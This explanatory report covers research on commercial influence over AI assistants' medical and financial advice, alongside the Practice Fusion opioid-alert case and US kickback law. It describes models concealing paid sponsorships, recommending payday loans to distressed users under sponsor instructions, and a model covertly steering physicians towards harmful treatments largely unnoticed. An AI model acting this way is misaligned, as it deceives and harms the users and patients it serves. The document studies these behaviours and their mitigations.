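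Jeannot lists further limits. Each conversation contained one advertisement and one question, but in a real market rival companies might both advertise, and their advertisements might partly cancel each other out. The effect could also fade or build up over a long conversation. The researchers did not test specialised medical tools, which some doctors use instead of general assistants.

Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for supplements without good evidence or for clearly inferior drugs. The models had presumably learned enough about these treatments in training that a short advertisement did not change their recommendations much. On this evidence, the main risk from a labelled drug advertisement is a biased choice among reasonable options. There is much less sign that it would lead a model to recommend something dangerous.

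Nobody knows yet whether the changed answers would alter what patients take. The researchers did not track prescriptions, patients' decisions or health outcomes. A patient who is recommended dapagliflozin still needs a prescription, and the prescriber may choose something else.

### Brand preferences with no advertisement present

A with-and-without test uses the answers without the advertisement as its baseline, but the reversals on dapagliflozin suggest that those answers are not always neutral. A model that never picks a suitable drug for heart failure is strongly biased against it, and never picking the drug is not obviously better advice than always picking it.

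Two weeks before the Mount Sinai paper, Sato, Ueda and colleagues published a study of such preferences in *Nature Health*. The team, from Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, analysed about 880,000 recommendations from five models, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a release from JST, the Japanese agency that supported the work. The models were MedGemma, which Google built for medical use, and four general models: Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

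The researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of disease and drug, and varied the patients' demographic and economic circumstances (Wanjek, 2026, *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*). Each scenario specified the active ingredient, the chemical that produces the drug's effect, so the model only had to choose among products containing it. The antidepressant sertraline, for instance, is sold under the brand name Zoloft and in cheaper generic versions under its own name.

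For each ingredient, a single product took an average of 97.5% of the models' first choices. US regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products per ingredient, so an even spread would have given each about 18%. The favourites were mostly brand-name drugs, products that ranked high in Google searches and products with their own Wikipedia pages. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models tended to overlook recently approved products and those that doctors prescribe most often. Some recommended products were no longer on sale.

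The researchers estimated that replacing the products patients received with the models' choices would add $55.6 million a year to what pharmacies pay, about eleven times the original total. The original total must have been only about $5 million, so the ratio is more informative than the dollar amount. The estimate also comes from a simulation that assumes every recommendation is followed. US pharmacists can usually substitute a generic when a prescription names a brand, which would remove much of the extra cost.

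Asking the models to favour cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but they still chose mostly from a few products. A patient who mentions being short of money may therefore get a better answer, though not necessarily the cheapest suitable one.

The wording of the question also matters, since asking for products, as the Osaka team did, invites brand names. The table uses figures from *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, to show how often models used a drug's brand name, alone or beside the generic one, when they mentioned the drug.

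| Drug | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |

For sertraline, the models used the generic name alone in about three-quarters of these answers and the brand name alone in fewer than 1%, which is much less alarming than 97.5%. Patients saw brand names more often than clinicians did, perhaps because the models were matching the words that patients use. A familiar name can make an answer easier to follow, but it also promotes the brand for free to the people least likely to know that a cheaper equivalent exists.

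Past marketing may explain some of the Osaka result. Companies spend heavily to make a brand familiar, people then write about it and search for it, and models learn from what people write. But the study found an association with visibility and cannot show that marketing caused it. The first product on the market usually attracts the most writing, whatever its maker spends on promotion.

Research on ordinary consumer goods supports part of this explanation. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), which covers products such as cordless drills and hiking jackets, Google search interest best predicted how prominently six models recommended a brand. Advertising spending added little to the prediction once the researchers accounted for search interest and other measures. Advertising could still affect recommendations indirectly, because it leads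 people to search for a brand, and holding search interest fixed removes that part of its effect.

In the same study, the models often left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a product category. Adding a shopper's goals and constraints could bring missing brands back. A patient could similarly mention kidney function, other medicines and a monthly budget, which might widen the range of drugs the model considers.

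*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports an extreme case. Three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. They chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This shows how hard it could be for a new product to get a first mention without paying for one, though choosing a familiar name is not irrational and many shoppers would do the same.

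These preferences limit what an auditor can learn by comparing answers with and without an advertisement. If a model already picks one brand 97.5% of the time, an advertisement for that brand can add at most 2.5 percentage points. The auditor would find almost no effect and might conclude that the answers were free of commercial influence, although the brand had gained its advantage before the advertisement was shown. An advertisement for a cheap generic could shift the model's choices by 50 points and look much worse in the audit, even though it would save patients money.

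The comparison is still a good test of whether the payment changed the advice. Judging whether the advice was good requires another standard, such as what an independent pharmacist who knows the patient's needs and current prices would choose. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, those answers could still favour brands the public already knows.

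### Whether a doctor would notice

People who ask an assistant about a prescription drug usually have to see a doctor before taking it, and doctors increasingly consult AI models themselves. A doctor who reviews a model's advice might be expected to notice if the model is steering the user. A randomised experiment by Barrit and colleagues, published in October 2026, is relevant here, although it did not involve advertising.

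In Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues' *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from an AI model. The cases came from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions, and all the physicians had expertise in it. Each physician unknowingly used the same model in two conditions. The researchers had told the model to steer the physician towards correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were which.

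| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the misaligned model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

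The experiment has no figure for physicians working alone. The other model actively guided them towards the right answer, so the 47-point gap combines the harm from one model with the help from the other. The physicians were also deciding on anonymised cases rather than treating patients in person. On a ward, a colleague, nurse or pharmacist might have objected to some of the worst decisions.

A drug advertisement is a much weaker influence than a model that works towards a harmful goal throughout a conversation, so there is no reason to expect it to mislead half of all doctors. But it may be harder to notice. Most physicians in this experiment saw nothing odd even though the model was recommending options that experts in their own field considered harmful. A recommendation of dapagliflozin for a patient with heart failure, where the drug is suitable, contains no error to notice. The doctor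 would need to know that the model would have named a different drug without the advertisement, which a single answer doesn't show.

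## AI models asked to promote payday loans

A company can instruct a model to promote a sponsor instead of showing it an advertisement. Wu and colleagues gave models such an instruction in their flight-booking experiment. They did the same with models advising people in financial trouble, where the sponsors were two payday lenders. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders in at least 60% of their replies, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did.

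### Seven conflicts between a user and a sponsor

Wu and colleagues derived seven situations in which a model can serve the user or the company. They drew on US consumer protection law, which can treat undisclosed paid rankings as deceptive, and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which people tell the truth, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. The loan examples below are invented.

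| Situation | How a model could favour a lender that pays | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsor's costs more | Recommend the dearer of two identical loans | Choice between two flights |
| The user has already chosen another company | Interrupt a credit union application to suggest the sponsor | Booking a chosen flight |
| The user wants both products described | Praise the sponsor's loan without good reason | Booking a chosen flight |
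| The user might distrust a paid recommendation | Leave out the payment | Booking a chosen flight |
| The sponsor's product has a flaw | Leave out the fee | Booking a chosen flight, with price as the flaw |
| The model could do the task itself | Send the user to a paid budgeting service instead of drawing up a budget | A maths problem |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommend a payday loan | Advice to people short of money |

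### Flight recommendations and apparent income

In the flight test, the user wanted to travel from New York to Mumbai, and the model was given two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsored one usually cost more than twice as much, although the paper's summary gives the ratio as "almost twice". Most of the 23 models still favoured the sponsored flight.

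On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer. The researchers signalled income mainly through occupation, such as neurosurgeon or warehouse worker, but the users' reasons for travelling also differed. The well-off users were mostly visiting friends, taking a holiday or going to a concert, while the poorer ones were dealing with problems at home, at work or in the family. Those reasons, rather than income, may explain some of the gap.

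In another test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often mentioned a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The rate was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so a model that refuses to promote a harmful product may still conceal a sponsorship. Models hid the sponsored flight's price less often, 21% of the time on average, and the researchers found no false statements about either flight.

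The 65% figure depends heavily on which model scores the replies. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with other models and had three models score the same 1,000 replies. Two classified about a third of the replies as concealing sponsorship, and the other classified only 5% that way. These shares are not comparable with the 65% because they include replies that never mentioned a sponsored flight.

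### What a two-week loan of $500 costs

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that usually falls due on the borrower's next payday. With the $75 fee from the earlier example, someone who borrows $500 owes $575 two weeks later. The annual rate is:

($75 ÷ $500) × (365 ÷ 14) = 0.15 × 26.07 = 3.91, or about 391%

If a borrower can repay $575 after two weeks, a lender could fairly object that nobody pays 391% on such a loan, and that $75 is a small price for keeping a home. But someone who was $500 short this month may not have $575 by the due date. If the lender accepts only the fee and renews the loan, the borrower pays another $75 every two weeks and still owes $500. After 14 weeks, the fees total $525, more than the original loan.

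A loan of the same size at 30% a year would cost $5.75 for two weeks. Paying the rent late could also be cheaper, for instance if the landlord charges a $50 late fee.

### The payday loan experiment

Wu and colleagues told the models to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The paper states that models recognise both companies as predatory without searching the web. The user then described one of five problems, chosen at random, and asked what to do:

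- The rent was due in a few days and the user was a few hundred dollars short.
- The user needed a laptop for school.
- The user's car needed a new or repaired engine.
- The user could not afford insulin for a younger brother.
- The user had just gambled away their life savings.

None of these users asked for a loan. A good adviser might suggest asking the landlord for more time, borrowing a laptop from the school, or asking a pharmacist about cheaper insulin. Recommending a loan to the gambler is the hardest to defend, since it would give them more money to lose.

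GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next suggested the payday lenders in every reply when they answered with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never did so when it replied directly, and did so in 1% of replies when it reasoned first.

Any of the models could leave out the lenders and still follow the instruction if it judged the loan unnecessary. Wu and colleagues conclude from Claude's results that the instruction did not automatically lead models to promote the lenders. That seems right, though the experiment leaves much unclear about what the other nine models were doing.

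The paper does not explain how the researchers decided that a reply had suggested a lender. Their count might include both a reply that sends the user straight to SpeedyCash and one that lists five cheaper options and names SpeedyCash as a last resort, with a warning about the fee. The second is much better advice. The researchers also give one rate for all five problems, so readers cannot tell whether the gambler received better or worse advice than the person short of rent.

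The loan test also had no version without sponsors. Models would probably name these two companies much less often if nobody had mentioned them, but the size of the difference is unknown. The prompt gave no loan prices, so any warning about cost had to come from the model's training.

### How the researchers modelled the choice

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to the user's money and to the company's. They repeated the flight test with users who had between $400 and $200,000, and with commissions of 1%, 10% or 20%. They defined the benefit, or utility, to each side as:

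user's utility = value of the flight − (price ÷ user's wealth)

company's utility = basic profit + (commission rate × price)

They assumed that both flights were worth the same to the user and earned the company the same basic profit, so those terms cancel out. The model's choice then depends on the extra cost to the user and the commission:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

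The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance it doesn't, so a value of 0 means a 50% chance. α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight on the user's utility, and γ is the weight on the company's utility.

Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. A 10% commission on the more expensive flight earns the company $135 from either customer.

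The same reasoning makes a payday loan look very bad for the people most likely to take one. A $75 fee takes 37.5% of a borrower's wealth if they have $200 and 0.375% if they have $20,000, so the formula counts it as a hundred times worse for the poorer borrower. But the formula can't fully describe the loan decision, because it treats borrowing $500 and persuading a landlord to wait as equally useful, when their consequences are quite different.

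The published values of α are easy to misread because the equation uses log-odds, but the paper reports α as a probability. Its appendix gives almost the same values for a simpler version of the formula and labels them as probabilities. Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0.00 and a near-perfect fit, which makes sense if it never recommended the sponsored flight in this test. A log-odds of 0 would mean a 50% chance of recommending it, and no formula could predict such random choices so well.

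For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, α is 0.33, which means a 33% chance of recommending the sponsored flight under average conditions (a log-odds of −0.71). Its β is 0.81 and its γ is 0.35, both per standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the test. If the extra cost relative to wealth rises by one standard deviation, the log-odds falls to −1.52 and the probability to 18%. If the commission rises by one standard deviation instead, the probability rises to 41%. Like most of the models, GPT-5.1 therefore responded more to the user's finances than to the company's income.

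Models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average when users could afford only the cheaper one. When users could afford neither, the rate was 31.5%, even though buying the sponsored ticket would have left them deeper in debt.

### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg tested ten open models (which anyone can download and run) and two older OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the payday loan test, the OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Rates for individual open models ranged from 79% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 100% for three others.

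These figures are based on keyword matching. A reply counted as a promotion if it contained either lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" or "title loan", whatever it said about them, so "Avoid payday loans if you can" would count. This is a serious weakness in a test about debt, because good advice often includes a warning against payday loans.

The researchers checked 30 random replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show this. Even if all 30 had been scored correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The results are good evidence that the instruction made payday lending come up in nearly every conversation, but weaker evidence that the models recommended it every time.

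The study also repeated the test of wealth and commission on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to users with $500 and 88% to 93% of the time to users with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. This supports the finding by Wu and colleagues that the user's wealth matters more than the commission. It also suggests that the model responded to the request to favour a sponsor and hardly at all to the size of the commission.

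Maier and colleagues' α of 0.81 for this model is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while the original 0.86 is a probability. The two results therefore differ by about 17 percentage points, although Maier and colleagues report that they nearly match.

### Asking for a neutral table

In the flight test, Maier and colleagues reduced sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to the user's message. It asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

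The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut it to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%.

Maier and colleagues do not think this solves the loan case. They argue that teaching people to ask better questions or building price comparison sites helps only those who can shop around, which people in financial distress cannot do. They conclude that training models to refuse such promotions is the only control left.

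In the flight test, the model already had the better option, and a table made its lower price obvious. But the loan test gave the model only the names of two payday lenders, so even a neutral table would list only payday loans. The cheapest way to deal with the rent problem may be to call the landlord, which wouldn't appear in any list of lenders.

It might be better to ask the model to compare the total cost of every way to cover the shortfall, including ways that involve no borrowing. Maier and colleagues did not test this request in the loan case, so it might work better than they expect, though a frightened person would still have to think of asking.

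The conclusion that only training can help is too strong. A company can refuse payday lenders as sponsors, and a government can ban such sponsorships. Borrowers also lose money only if they take the loan, so there is still time after the recommendation for a warning or a second opinion.

### Instructions and dispositions

Some critics think these experiments show very little about the models. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models favoured sponsors because the researchers told them to. It argues that following instructions is generally good for safety, and that the results are no evidence that ChatGPT or Claude is steering anyone towards sponsors now.

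The objection is right about current products. The rates describe what would happen if an operator (the company that runs the assistant) wrote such an instruction, not how often people encounter this behaviour. The operator would decide whether to take a payday lender's money and name the lender in the system prompt.

But following instructions does not alone explain why results differed between models and tasks. Wu and colleagues used the same conditional instruction in a test where students asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model solved the problem. GPT-5.1 never mentioned the sponsors, while Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in 25% of its replies. When the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 mentioned them in 71% of its replies, and Claude's rate was at or near zero.

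GPT-5.1 may have left out the study services because it had already solved the problem itself, but it could not provide the missing rent money. Claude was apparently more likely to mention an unnecessary service than a harmful one. In both cases, the operator supplied the sponsor, but training largely determined when the model promoted it, so the developer shares responsibility for the result.

An operator also can't rely on an added instruction to protect its customers. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interests but kept the request to favour sponsors. Most models shifted towards the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In the replication, the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. Removing the sponsor from the system prompt would be simpler and more reliable.

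Legal scholars also see responsibility as shared. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that a model trained to follow the operator's instructions risks breaching the legal principle of loyalty when those instructions are secret and conflict with the user's. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, proposes a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains the model and the company that offers it to users.

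### Later tests

A model may also favour someone without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on investments such as research. The cut could raise profits enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told every model to be objective and varied whom it reported to.

When the models reported to the chief executive, they recommended cuts 8.1 points deeper if the bonus was at stake, on a scale from 0 (no cut) to 100 (a full cut). The increase was 4.3 points when they reported to an outside auditor, a small and statistically uncertain difference (p = 0.065). A follow-up found a clearer gap of 8 points between a bonus for the model's own boss and one for another executive. Five of the eight models recommended significantly deeper cuts when their boss's bonus was at stake, but most of the eight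 were already old. This is modest evidence that telling a model who gains can be enough to shift its advice.

By contrast, telling a newer OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, about a shop's commercial interest had no effect in a small experiment. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had the model ask a simulated shopper one question, after which a separate program recommended one of two products. The program recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases, whether or not Li told the model that the shop would benefit from selling it and instructed the model to remain helpful. The figure rose to 70% when Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out its rival's.

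Li's test covered only 40 cases with invented preferences, and its mild instruction was weaker than a request to promote someone. Still, the test shows a form of steering that would be hard to spot in a conversation about loans. An assistant could ask whether the borrower cares more about fast approval or an easy application, without ever asking about cost, and an honest answer either way could lead to a payday lender.

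Li also cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026), *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, which varied whom a shopping assistant worked for. According to its subtitle, assigning a role induces sponsorship bias. If so, an operator might influence recommendations just by describing the assistant as the shop's employee.

None of these later experiments repeats the payday loan test, and developers have since replaced the models that Wu and colleagues used. Researchers are also trying to train models directly to be loyal to users. *Loyal Agents* (2026) provides 1,751 examples about financial advice, 1,357 of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. The benchmark does not test whether the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of conflict, so a model that learned to resist a misleading sponsored ranking might still promote a lender named in its system prompt.

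## Payments in doctors' software: Practice Fusion and OpenEvidence

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made free software for doctors, accepted a real sponsorship, unlike the ones researchers invented for the flight and payday loan experiments. In 2016 it agreed to take almost $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the kind of drug the sponsor sold. The alert appeared about 230 million times in under three years. Many US doctors now use OpenEvidence, an AI service that is also free to them and also takes money from drug companies. It sells advertisements and promises that the ads cannot affect its answers.

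### How an opioid maker paid for an alert

Practice Fusion's software stored electronic health records, which hold each patient's history, test results and prescriptions. Tens of thousands of healthcare providers used it, generally for free. Part of the company's income came from drug companies, which paid for clinical decision support alerts. These messages appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest a test, an assessment or a treatment.

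Practice Fusion admitted what it had done in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), a court document that calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". In later charges against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, the department named Purdue as the company that paid. Purdue sold three extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones.

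Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. They first discussed an alert that would check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its leading opioid, and Practice Fusion offered an alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of all three products. The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids.

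Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They kept these figures out of the written proposal and planned to explain them in person. One executive wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study". The contract, effective from March 2016, set a price of $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. Under the contract, the project would also follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product.

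Purdue's marketing staff helped write the alert. In January 2016, its director of e-marketing asked for a checkbox where doctors could record starting a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping this would prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. A Practice Fusion sales director, who was not a physician, then sent back a draft listing extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain.

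### What the alert told doctors

The finished product was three alerts. The first was for recording the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third prompted the doctor to make a follow-up plan and listed nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "opioid therapy", with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets.

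That menu presented extended-release opioids and physical therapy as equal options, even for a patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. A doctor could have missed the problem, since every item on the menu suits some patients. In March 2016, four months before the alerts went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidelines recommending other treatments over opioids for chronic pain. The agency advised doctors who did start an opioid to choose an immediate-release one at the lowest effective dose. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alerts and left the recommendations out.

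The menu named no brand, but Purdue would still collect most of the money from any growth in the market for branded extended-release opioids, because it held 83% of that market, according to an internal email. Paid recommendations in AI answers could work the same way. A sponsor could pay for its whole class of drugs to appear more often, and an auditor would not detect this by searching the answers for the sponsor's name.

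It is harder to say how much the alerts changed treatment. Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that it saw "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, and it later admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Neither statement gives the size of the difference. Providers who treat more people in pain would have received more alerts, and would have prescribed more opioids even without them.

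At the same meeting, Practice Fusion reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have had the worst pain to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that the drugs failed. A Purdue lawyer who attended had doubts about the programme and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then sent documents for a legal review, but the documents did not explain the programme's commercial purpose. The alerts ran until spring 2019.

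### How the $145 million was divided

The resolution had a criminal part and a civil part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25.4 million |
| Forfeited proceeds of the crime | Nearly $1 million |
| Civil settlement with the federal government | About $113.4 million |
| Civil settlements with states | Up to $5.2 million |

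The total is about 150 times what Purdue agreed to pay, but only part of it was for the opioid alert. The civil settlement also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had sponsored and an allegation that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software to obtain certification. Practice Fusion admitted the facts of the opioid case, but the other claims remain allegations.

According to those allegations, sponsors chose which guidelines an alert relied on, set the conditions that triggered it and in some cases drafted its wording. The close equivalents in an AI assistant are the documents it retrieves, the questions that lead it to mention a treatment, and the instructions in its system prompt.

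Practice Fusion avoided a criminal trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets certain conditions. The agreement allowed drug companies to go on paying for alerts, but an independent organisation had to approve any future sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. This makes some sense, because sponsored alerts can be useful. The alert that Purdue first discussed, which would have checked for a history of substance abuse, might have protected patients.

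Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had broken the agreement. The company denied this but, according to EHRIntelligence, settled in March 2022 by paying $200,000 and accepting 11 more weeks of supervision.

Doctors could not tell from the menu who had asked for each line, and the payments came to light only because investigators could demand documents. Prosecutors gave the company no credit for voluntary disclosure in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. They noted that it had failed to identify the conduct even after they formally asked for records about the sponsor.

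### The Anti-Kickback Statute

Practice Fusion broke a federal law called the Anti-Kickback Statute. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully ask for or accept something of value in return for recommending a product, or arranging its purchase, if a federal health programme may pay for any of it. Offering or giving it is also a crime. The main programmes are Medicare, which mostly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

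Prosecutors do not have to show that the product was wrong for the patient. Since *United States v. Greber* (1985), federal appeals courts have also held that a payment can be illegal if one of its purposes was to induce business paid for by federal health programs, even if it also paid for genuine work. A drug maker that paid for dapagliflozin to be recommended to Medicare patients with heart failure could therefore break the law even though the drug suits most of them.

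The link to federal programmes also explains the large civil settlements. Since 2010, a bill sent to Medicare or Medicaid as a result of a kickback has counted as a false claim, for which the government can recover three times its losses. Appeals courts disagree about what "as a result" means. The Third Circuit requires only a link between the kickback and the bill, while the First, Sixth and Eighth Circuits require proof that the bill would not have existed without the kickback. For an AI assistant, that proof would come close to a comparison of its answers with and without the payment, and the company's own records might supply it.

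The statute can apply to an AI company, since it covers anyone and Practice Fusion was a software company with no patients. If a drug maker paid to have a Medicare-covered drug placed in an AI's answers, the arrangement would fit the law's wording about payment for "recommending". A user who asked which diabetes drug to take might then have more legal protection than one who asked where to borrow $500, because the statute does not apply to loans. The statute also does not cover supplements or other products that patients buy entirely with their own money.

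Ordinary advertising carries much less legal risk. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), the Seventh Circuit overturned the conviction of a man whose company sold orthopaedic braces and paid marketing firms to find customers. The court reasoned that those firms had no power over the doctors, who could refuse the orders and often did. An AI company could make the same argument about labelled advertisements, but less easily about a recommendation written into the answer, because people consult the assistant for its advice.

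### Disclosure, public reporting and gifts

Medicine's other rules on payment mostly apply to doctors or to the companies that pay them. The best-known court decision on disclosure is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia. His doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen and, without telling him, used his cells to develop a valuable cell line. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests, including financial ones, that are unrelated to the patient's health but may affect their medical judgment. A doctor who does not may be liable for breach of fiduciary duty or for treating the patient without informed consent.

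The court also held that the university, a researcher and two companies involved in the project had no such duty of their own, because none of them was Moore's doctor. An AI company could rely on that part of the decision, although a court might rule differently if the company presented its assistant as the user's doctor. *Moore* is also only California law. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to allow a separate fiduciary claim against a doctor who had not disclosed financial incentives to limit referrals.

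The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report most payments and gifts to doctors and teaching hospitals. Congress later added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. The US government publishes the reports in Open Payments, a database that anyone can search by a doctor's name. The law does not cover payments to software companies, so a drug maker must report a $20 lunch for one doctor but not $1 million paid to a company whose software advises thousands of them. Extending the law to AI companies that advise on treatment would be fairly simple and would at least show how much each drug maker pays them.

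Under the American Medical Association's ethical code, doctors should refuse cash from companies with a direct interest in their treatment decisions, and any gift that comes with an expectation of something in return. They may accept other gifts only if these are of minimal value and directly benefit patients. The code does not bind AI companies, but it raises the question of whether doctors should accept free software that drug companies pay for, which is worth something to a doctor and may well benefit patients. Doctors have long accepted free medical journals on similar terms.

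### Whether small payments change prescribing

Many doctors believe that an inexpensive meal cannot influence them. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared Open Payments records with the Medicare prescriptions of 279,669 physicians. It covered four heavily promoted brand-name drugs that had cheaper alternatives in the same class. Of the 63,524 payments connected with those drugs, 95% were meals, and the average value was under $20.

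The researchers reported odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that doctors who had received a single meal had twice the odds of choosing the promoted drug over others in its class, compared with doctors who had received none. The last column converts each ratio into a share of prescriptions, using the average for all the doctors as a rough starting point.

| Promoted drug | Use | Average share of its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Approximate share implied |
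|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates. The relative differences are large given how little the meals cost, but the absolute differences are at most about two prescriptions in a hundred.

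DeJong and colleagues did not claim that the meals caused the difference. Drug companies send representatives to doctors who already prescribe a product or seem likely to, and doctors who like a drug may be more willing to attend a lunch about it. Some of the prescriptions also came before the meals, because the payment records covered only August to December 2013 and the prescription records covered the whole year.

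Later studies dealt with some of these problems. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits and gifts from drug representatives. It compared 2,126 doctors there with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions. The promoted drugs lost 1.67 percentage points of market share, from an average of about 19%. Each hospital's policy applied to its doctors whether or not they favoured a drug, so their own interest in the drug is a less likely explanation. However, the hospitals chose when to act and may have made other changes at the same time.

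*Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) compared each doctor's use of a particular drug before and after a payment, which controls for any lasting preference for that drug. Paid and unpaid doctors had similar prescribing trends before the payment, but the paid doctors prescribed more of the drug in the months just after it. This is good evidence that the promotion had an effect, although a representative might have timed a visit to match a doctor's growing interest.

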